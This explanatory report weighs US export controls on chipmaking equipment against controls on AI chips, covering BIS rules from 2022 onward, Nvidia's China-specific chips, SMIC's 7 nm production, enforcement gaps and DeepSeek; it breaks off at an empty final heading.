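# Should US export controls target chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips themselves?

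## What do the two kinds of control restrict, and why did the US adopt both?

Export controls bar companies from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence. One set of rules covers AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run large AI models, and another covers chipmaking equipment, the machines that factories need to produce those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers both. The chip controls limit China's compute, the total processing power available to its developers, while the equipment controls limit how many chips it can make for itself. In early December 2026 Congress was considering measures of both kinds for the annual defense bill, and people who work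 on the subject disagree about which kind does more to slow China. Much of that disagreement depends on how AI chips are made.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips in factories called fabs.

A fab starts with a polished silicon disc called a wafer and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a deposition machine lays a thin film of material, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print the circuit. An etching machine cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection machines look for defects before the next layer goes on. ASML, a Dutch company, leads the world in lithography. Applied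 Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell many of the deposition and etching machines, and KLA of the United States specialises in inspection.

None of these machines is much use without the others. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) describes the case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that had just built a $6 billion plant. In 2018 BIS put the company on its Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence, over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Applied Materials' staff left the plant the same day. Engineers from KLA, Lam and ASML soon followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Khan suggests that ASML may have withdrawn its engineers because its lithography machines had little value in a fab without deposition, etching or inspection equipment.

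Engineers sort chipmaking technology into generations called nodes, named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The names no longer measure any one feature of the chip, but a smaller node still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per calculation. Progress from node to node depends heavily on the light in the lithography machine. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best of these, called immersion DUV machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*), and none has ever gone to China. A fab without EUV can still print finer features than its immersion machines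 manage in one pass by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning, but this takes longer and adds chances for error.

The last stage is packaging, in which manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the AI processor in the same package. Ordinary memory can't supply data as fast as the processor can use it, so without high-bandwidth memory the processor would be idle much of the time.

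Chip controls restrict the finished product at the end of this sequence, while equipment controls apply near the beginning, to the tools a Chinese fab would use to carry out the middle stage itself.

### What Washington controlled before 2022

Neither kind of control was wholly new. According to Khan, the US list of controlled goods in October 2020 already included EUV machines and some deposition equipment. It left out etching and inspection machines, as well as graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips. Officials approved most of the licence applications they received, and US exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

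The stricter measures targeted particular companies, and the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, showed how the two kinds of control could work together. BIS listed Huawei in 2019, which cut it off from American suppliers but left it free to order chips from TSMC. In 2020 BIS closed that route with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Any fab in the world that used American machines now needed permission to make chips for Huawei, so TSMC's dependence on American equipment allowed Washington to block its sales to the company.

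### The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended US restrictions from named companies to the whole of China. Its chip controls required a licence to send China any chip above a performance threshold, or any computer containing one, and officials were to presume denial. A foreign direct product rule applied the requirement to chips made abroad, which was essential because Nvidia's are made in Taiwan. A less noticed provision required a Chinese company that had designed such a chip with American software to get a licence before sending the production technology out of China, so Chinese designers could not simply hire a foreign fab. Further clauses covered parts for supercomputers and tightened the rules for 28 organisations already on the Entity List.

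The equipment half had three parts. BIS added eleven kinds of deposition machine to its control list, in minute detail: one entry covers machines that can fill holes narrower than 40 nm, and more than five times as deep as they are wide, with tungsten or cobalt and leave no gap. A second, broader provision looked at the customer. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if it knew the item would help make chips at a fab in China that produced any of the following:

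- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nm or below;
- NAND, the flash memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Exporters of chipmaking equipment and materials also needed a licence if they did not know what the fab made. Some companies protested that this reversed the usual burden of proof. BIS replied that its missile controls had worked that way for about 19 years.

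The third part required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence to ship, arrange or service equipment for such fabs, even where the equipment was wholly foreign and outside US jurisdiction. Because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, this also affected fabs that had already bought all the equipment they wanted. BIS relied on a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, declaring that help with advanced chipmaking "could involve" support for such weapons, which Allen and Goldston call a novel judgment. Fabs in China that belonged to American or allied companies got case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal.

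BIS expected the chip provisions to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year and the new equipment list about 50. Chips are small and change hands in many transactions, while the machines are large and go to a few fabs.

### The administration's reasons

Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser described the change of aim in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the old policy was a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and that it no longer suited the times. In foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

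In the rule, BIS justifies the controls mostly by citing weapons and repression. It says China was using advanced chips and supercomputers for military planning, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and was using AI to track its own citizens. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian firms to defence work, made it hard to tell a harmless buyer from a military one. This is the main argument for restricting exports to the whole country instead of to a list of suspect buyers.

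A public commenter pointed out a weakness in the military argument, writing that Chinese weapons rely mainly on older chips made in China, which the controls barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision published a year later, acknowledged that certain weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. The military argument therefore depends more on the most advanced systems and on what AI may do for armed forces than on most of China's current weapons. Sullivan's aim is wider and does not depend on any particular weapon. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was blunter in December 2023, in a remark that Allen and Goldston quote: "No way are we going to let them catch up."

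The US appears to have adopted both controls because either would have left a gap on its own, though BIS never said so explicitly. Chinese AI developers in 2022 ran largely on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, a supply that a ban on equipment alone would have left untouched. If the US had banned only chips, Chinese fabs would have gained a large captive market and remained free to buy American machines to serve it. The clause on Chinese designs also makes the equipment rules more relevant, because a designer who cannot use TSMC must turn to a fab in China, where those rules apply. BIS did say that China's ability to make its own advanced chips would be contrary to US security interests, and a chip ban alone does nothing to prevent China from developing that ability.

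Speed mattered for both kinds of control. When companies complained that they had been given no time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### The chip threshold, worked through

The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it passed two tests together. The first was for raw calculating power, by a measure that BIS later named total processing performance:

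total processing performance = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so multiplying operations per second by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The limit was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The second test was whether the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary memory. Large models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link hampers the whole cluster.

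Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, sat just over both lines. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data. The rule ignores that mode.)

The company then made the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of its newer and much faster H100 with the link cut to about 400 gigabytes a second. At 989 trillion operations a second, the H800 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the performance limit. It was still legal because the rule covered only chips that reached both the performance and communication thresholds, and its link was too slow. The slower link was a modest handicap. In October 2023, BIS wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable" capability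 for training AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on H800s, as Allen and Goldston report.

The 2023 revision therefore dropped the communication test from the thresholds. A score of 4,800 was now enough on its own, and that caught the H800. BIS also foresaw the next way round, which was to buy a larger number of weaker chips. Three chips that score 1,600 each add up to 4,800. So it added a measure called performance density, the total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Data-centre chips now fell into two bands:

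- A licence, with a presumption of refusal for China, for a score of 4,800 or more, or for a score of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object, for a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or for a score of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia responded with the H20. The table uses Nvidia's published figures for the A100 and figures reported by the trade press for the two China-only chips.

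| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 |

The H20 falls below every threshold, two of them narrowly. Its score is 32 points short of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which chips with its score are restricted. Nvidia kept the chip full-sized but gave it about 15% of the H800's calculating power. The large area, normally a disadvantage, helped by lowering the density. The new thresholds didn't cover memory or links, so the H20 could have plenty of both. That makes it poor for training but fairly good for running finished models, which depends more on memory. US policy on selling the H20 and its successors has changed repeatedly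 since 2025.

The 2023 rule also targeted workarounds. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries and, in other countries, to buyers headquartered in China.

### Equipment and memory, 2023 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a companion rule on equipment at the same time, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It added machines to the control list and for the first time covered some immersion DUV models when they were bound for advanced fabs. By then, the Dutch and Japanese governments were introducing their own controls.

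The Biden administration made its last major revision to the equipment controls on 2 December 2024. As Allen and Goldston describe it, BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and greatly widened the foreign direct product rule for equipment. US controls could now reach a foreign-made machine if it contained any American chip, and chips made with American machines counted as American. That definition in effect covers every chip in the world, and all modern chipmaking machines need chips to run.

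The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory. This memory is a finished chip, but restricting it works rather like an equipment control, because the companies that need to buy it separately are those that make AI chips, such as Huawei with its Ascend line. Nvidia's customers get the memory already packaged with the processor. Almost all of the world's supply comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from Micron. Even if a Chinese fab can make good processors, the number of complete AI chips depends on how much memory Chinese firms have stockpiled or can still get from abroad, until they can produce it in quantity themselves.

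## Why do some analysts put equipment first, and have the equipment controls held?

The case for concentrating on equipment is older than the 2022 rules. Khan and Flynn (2020) noted in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that a leading-edge fab cost more than $10 billion and that fewer companies could afford each new generation. They counted 94 chipmakers that had or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, and only three at 5 nm. If the world has room for just a handful of advanced fabs, it matters whether they are in China or in the United States and allied countries. Beijing was subsidising its leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), at more than 40% of revenue. But equipment makes up as much as 80% of the cost of a fab, and the United States, the Netherlands and Japan supplied over 90% of the world market, compared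 with about 2% for China.

Khan and Flynn proposed that those three countries stop licensing exports of lithography machines that can make chips at 45 nm or below, and of other equipment that China couldn't get elsewhere. They projected that as China's existing machines wore out, its share of world fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% if more advanced chips counted for more. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could sell to commercial customers while refusing the armed forces and surveillance agencies. The commercial sales were meant to give Chinese customers less reason to turn to domestic fabs.

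Khan (2021) worked out the details in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A ban on EUV and immersion lithography machines needed agreement only from the Netherlands and Japan. Smuggling was also a smaller worry than it is with chips, because chipmaking machines fill rooms, break easily, and are usually installed with the manufacturer's help. Khan knew of no case of one being diverted in China.

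Khan also saw a financial case for controlling equipment instead of chips. World demand for chips doesn't depend on where the fabs are, so if China can't build a fab, someone else will build one and buy much the same machines. Khan therefore expected toolmakers to lose revenue in the short run but very little in the long run. American chip companies would have no such replacement for their Chinese customers, who were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on US and allied chips. Beijing, by comparison, spent $15 billion a year on subsidies. Khan warned that a broad chip ban could do the US industry irreparable harm.

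Controlling lithography alone would be simplest, but China could then put all its subsidies into developing its own lithography machines. Khan saw wider controls as insurance, because China would have to replace many kinds of machine at once.

How much China would lose depends on the cutoff. The table gives Khan's 2021 estimates, which compare the cost of the chips China could still make with the cost of 5 nm chips, then the most advanced.

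| China loses equipment for | What the cutoff depends on | Cost of the chips left to China | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Immersion DUV, mostly | 25 times | Moderately effective, as China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm and below | Immersion DUV | 13 times | Highly effective, at least in the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for non-planar transistors | 5 times | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
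| 5 nm and below | EUV | Under 2 times | Hard for China to overcome, but perhaps too mild to matter much |

The October 2022 rule set its threshold for logic chips at 16/14 nm. In practice, China lost access to EUV machines but could still buy many immersion machines, which left it closer to the last row of the table than to the third.

Khan's view of chip sales has changed since then. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Khan and several co-authors argue against selling China any powerful AI chips. They still put equipment first for the long term and want to bar all immersion machines from the country, but they think chip controls do more in the short term. This is partly a change of degree, since Khan's 2021 paper had proposed monitoring AI chip sales and blocking dangerous users. The change in Khan's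 view of commercial sales is closer to a reversal. In 2020 Khan and Flynn favored such sales as a way to hold back Chinese fabs, which is roughly Nvidia's argument today. The 2025 paper rejects that argument on the grounds that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway, and that Beijing can reserve customers for it by regulation.

### How SMIC reached 7 nm

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made without EUV. The phone caused alarm in Washington, although Khan and Flynn had written in 2020 that the EUV ban would stop Chinese fabs from going beyond 7 nm, which implied that they might get that far. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that SMIC had already sold some 7 nm chips in 2022.

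SMIC did it with multi-patterning. The finest lines that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure depend on its light and its lens:

width of line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and is 1.35 for the best immersion machines. The factor k depends on how good the process is, and can't go below 0.25 in one exposure. With a good k of 0.28, an immersion machine prints lines of 0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm, with gaps of the same width. The tightest wiring in a typical 7 nm chip has lines and gaps of about 20 nm. The fab therefore prints one set of lines with their centers 80 nm apart, etches them thinner, and prints a second set in the gaps. Some layers need four exposures.

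TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, so the method works, but it is slow and wasteful. Each extra exposure requires more deposition and etching, and must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab needs one and a half to two times as much lithography machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. For the 5 nm process that SMIC is developing, they cite costs 40–50% above TSMC's and yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20%.

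Defects reduce yields more for AI processors than for phone chips, because AI processors are several times larger and a single defect can ruin the whole chip. Khan and his IFP co-authors cite yields of 5–20% for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, against a likely 60–80% for Nvidia's. A company that had to make a profit might give up at yields that low, but SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the cost.

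SMIC has improved since 2023 without clearly reaching the next node. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of a newer Huawei phone processor. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely, but the process was still in the 7 nm class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

### What the immersion machines could produce

Fedasiuk and Torres think Washington has underestimated how far China can go with immersion machines. ASML shipped 129 of them in 2024, and about 70% of its immersion sales went to Chinese buyers, which makes roughly 90 machines. Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour:

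275 wafers × 8,760 hours = 2.4 million passes a year

That is an upper limit, since it assumes the machine runs every hour of the year. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the fab has to do about a dozen of them two or four times. Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer.

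The margin is larger than it looks, because one wafer holds many dies. Suppose an Ascend die measures about 650 mm², so around 80 fit on a wafer, and 12.5% of them work, the midpoint of the reported yields. Each wafer then gives ten good dies, and Huawei needs 160,000 wafers. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, that comes to 16 million exposures, or the full-time work of about seven machines. If the yield is only 5%, Huawei needs about 17 machines. Real machines stop for maintenance, and many of the 90 went to fabs that make older chips or memory. Some may not have been in use. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies study with data up to 2024, reports that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Even so, a shortage of immersion machines is unlikely to keep Huawei from its target.

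Other parts of the process are scarcer. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) identified SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity as the most immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips. Multi-patterning also makes heavy use of etching and deposition machines, which US companies are not allowed to supply to advanced Chinese fabs.

High-bandwidth memory may be an even tighter limit. The IFP paper estimates that China's own production in 2026 would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the domestic memory could supply. Huawei would have to get the rest of the memory from its stockpile or from abroad.

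Meeting the target would still leave China far behind. The IFP paper estimates that a 910C has about a fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so 800,000 of them equal 160,000 B300s. It forecasts that US companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, most of them in TSMC's fabs. Huawei's output would be 2.3% of that. The lowest forecast it cites for Huawei is equivalent to 62,000 B300s, or 0.9%. It therefore estimates that Huawei will make 1–2% as much computing power as US companies. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the same range for the whole of China. That may be slightly low, because one set of analysts in the IFP paper put the output of all other Chinese designers in 2025 at half of Huawei's. If that ratio held in 2026, China's total would be between 1.3% and 3.5%.

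These figures are forecasts from 2025 and rest mainly on models of fab capacity. When IFP published its analysis, every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained TSMC dies from Huawei's stockpile and South Korean memory, so there was no direct proof that SMIC was making these chips in volume. More recent news hints at progress but gives no new total. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that Huawei has moved its next Ascend processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027, but an earlier launch doesn't show how many SMIC can make.

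### The gaps in the rules

China obtained most of its immersion machines legally. Khan was right that they are hard to smuggle, but buyers had little need to smuggle them while ASML could sell to any Chinese fab that the rules didn't cover.

*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes gaps in the equipment controls. McGuire isn't a neutral witness, having helped to develop the controls in government and wanting them tightened, but much of the testimony concerns sales that are easy to count. Countrywide controls cover EUV and certain other advanced machines. For many others, including some immersion models, the rules restrict sales only to particular fabs, and the owners of those fabs can set up new ones. McGuire lists plants with ties to Huawei that were missing from the Entity List, some across the street from plants that were on it. SMIC describes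 several of its new sites as 28 nm fabs, though McGuire says there is evidence of more advanced work there. BIS can't easily check, because it needs the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect.

BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Even in force, the rule would have done little to restrict a firm that worked for Huawei if Huawei owned little of it on paper.

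Servicing is another weakness in the controls. They bar American engineers from maintaining machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but McGuire says that allied companies still had staff on site, including at SMIC. Immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and McGuire doubts that China could keep them running without ASML. Allied suppliers could also sell most components to Chinese toolmakers, even where American suppliers could not.

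Chinese fabs used the time these gaps gave them to buy more immersion machines from ASML. They bought 90 in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire also cites an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which found that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only half. Five fabs now under comprehensive US controls were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker in those years, though BIS did not list some of them until December 2024.

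Allen argues that such half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls, because they give China a strong reason to replace foreign suppliers while still letting it buy from them. The gaps in the controls also make Khan's original argument hard to judge. Khan wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling immersion machines as well as EUV machines, and they never fully did. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, is an attempt to make them stop. The EUV ban had no such gaps and has had better results. McGuire calculates that China's most advanced fabs were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind in 2025.

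### Have the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics say that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers willing customers, which subsidies had never done. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make this case in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026). For years Chinese fabs preferred foreign machines because they were better. Once there was a risk that Washington would cut off the supply, the fabs had a reason to put up with domestic machines and help the makers improve them. Chinese companies' share of their home equipment market rose from about 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, it reached 40%. Khan had predicted in 2021 that Chinese toolmakers could lose local customers as advanced fabs closed, but the fabs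 kept expanding.

Allen replies that China had chosen this course long before. A 2015 Chinese government roadmap set targets for domestic equipment, including immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very fast both before and after the 2022 controls, though slightly faster before. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although the United States had placed no controls on that equipment.

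This is persuasive about China's motives but less so about the speed of its progress. Allen's market figures end in 2023, when Chinese firms had between 9.6% and 15% of the domestic market, so they miss the recent jump. Analysts count the market differently, though, so the jump may be smaller than it looks. One of Allen's own examples also supports the critics. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. No significant US controls applied to it then, but Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE the year before, and YMTC feared it would be next. Allen accepts that the controls made China want its own equipment more, but doubts that any concession now would change its mind.

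Shivakumar and colleagues think that Chinese toolmakers' recent gains probably come from equipment for older nodes. McGuire estimated in late 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. The controls may well have made American firms lose sales of ordinary equipment sooner than they otherwise would have, without bringing China much closer to making its own advanced chips.

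EUV lithography is the hardest test of the equipment controls. Shivakumar and colleagues relay reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A working prototype is still far from a machine that a fab can run all day. The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. Langdao Silex hopes to reach mass production in three to five years, but the light source is only one part of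 the machine. Experts cited in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. Khan's 2021 forecast was also at least a decade, and nothing so far contradicts it.

Immersion machines are a nearer prospect. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own in 2026, though only for limited commercial use and later than the 2015 roadmap had planned. SMIC and Huawei are testing a machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng, but it uses projection lenses from the German firm Zeiss, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how the lenses reached China. If the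 account is right, China's best domestic alternative to ASML still relies on a European component, and the allies' loose rules on parts could matter as much as their rules on whole machines.

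## What does denying the chips themselves add, and how much gets through?

Refusing a shipment of chips leaves a Chinese data centre short within months, whereas even perfectly enforced equipment controls would take years to reduce China's compute. Chinese fabs would keep the machines they already own, so the damage would build up only as those machines wore out and foreign rivals moved to newer nodes.

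*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains that researchers who study compute as a way to govern AI focus on chips because governments can count them and deny them to some buyers while still allowing sales to others, and because only a few companies supply them. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If that is roughly right, the number of chips China has in the next few years matters far more than the quality of its fabs in 2035. People who expect slower progress have less reason to prioritize chips over chipmaking equipment.

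Refusing to license chip exports cuts China's supply faster than a new equipment ban does. Suppose US companies make 100 units of AI chips a year and China makes 1 or 2, in line with the forecasts for 2026. If Washington licenses exports of 5 units, China's supply for the year rises to 6 or 7 units, 3.5 to 6 times what it would otherwise have been. Refusing the licences takes away all 5 units at once. A new equipment ban takes away almost nothing in the first year. If it stops Chinese output from doubling over three years, it cuts supply by 1 or 2 units a year by the end of that period.

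The 5 units are an assumption, but a plausible one. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 licensing rule could permit exports of up to a million H200-class chips. If a B300 does the work of about two and a half H200s, those exports would equal 400,000 B300s, or nearly 6% of what IFP expected US companies to make in 2026. China's starting point is also uncertain. With no exports and no smuggling, IFP expects the United States to obtain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. That would give China about 3 units, and 5 more would multiply its supply by roughly 2.6.

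### Nvidia's case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the US loses more from bans in the long run than it gains. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Huang argues that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese developers will rewrite their code for Huawei's chips, their orders will pay for Huawei's next chips, and Huawei will end up with a complete system to sell in other countries. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He kept to this view in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Its first principle is that the world's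 AI infrastructure should run on American technology, though its second is that Americans should get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else.

Switching software is difficult, but Huang's argument also assumes that Beijing would let Nvidia keep the market. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that H200 sales help Chinese developers cover their chip shortage in the short term but don't change China's push for its own chips. The bans don't seem to have put Chinese developers off Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* that they are looking for ways to rent its newest chips because they doubt that domestic hardware will catch up soon.

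Both sides have money at stake. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US restricted exports of the chips in 2025. Anthropic sells no chips, but it competes with Chinese developers who charge less or give their models away, and it buys scarce computing power. It stands to gain on both counts if fewer chips go to China. The two companies also share some financial interests, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

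### Chip sales since 2025

US policy has alternated between these positions. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In July the department agreed to allow the sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from them. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

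In December 2025 President Trump said the US would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's calculating power. Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. BIS put the policy into effect in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the government collected a 25% tariff on them. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

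Beijing again held back the purchases. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese authorities would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 chips is only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have booked most of the sales in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high.

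On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Nvidia's Colette Kress did not explain why. If an H200 costs about $27,000, the quarter's sales came to roughly 90,000 chips, or half a unit in the illustration above. That is far below the ceiling, and Beijing was as responsible for that as Washington. But it is still a quarter to a half of a full year's production by China's own fabs in the illustration.

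### What DeepSeek shows

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, describes a final training run on 2,048 H800s that cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence of a badly drawn threshold than of what happens when a country can't get good chips, although many commentators decided that it showed the chip controls had failed.

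Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it had. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. Nvidia could not lawfully sell the H100 to China, and it maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which are newer and also banned.

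DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having used less computing power in training. A company can use chips efficiently and still be short of them. It would do even better with more chips, and its American rivals can copy its methods.

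Chinese companies have continued to release strong models, but they have not had to rely on Chinese chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* says compute shortages are slowing Chinese developers, and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as China's whole AI industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that better algorithms, useful small models and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. That is a fair objection to relying on chip controls for ever, but it does little to weaken an argument about the next two or three years.

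### How much gets through

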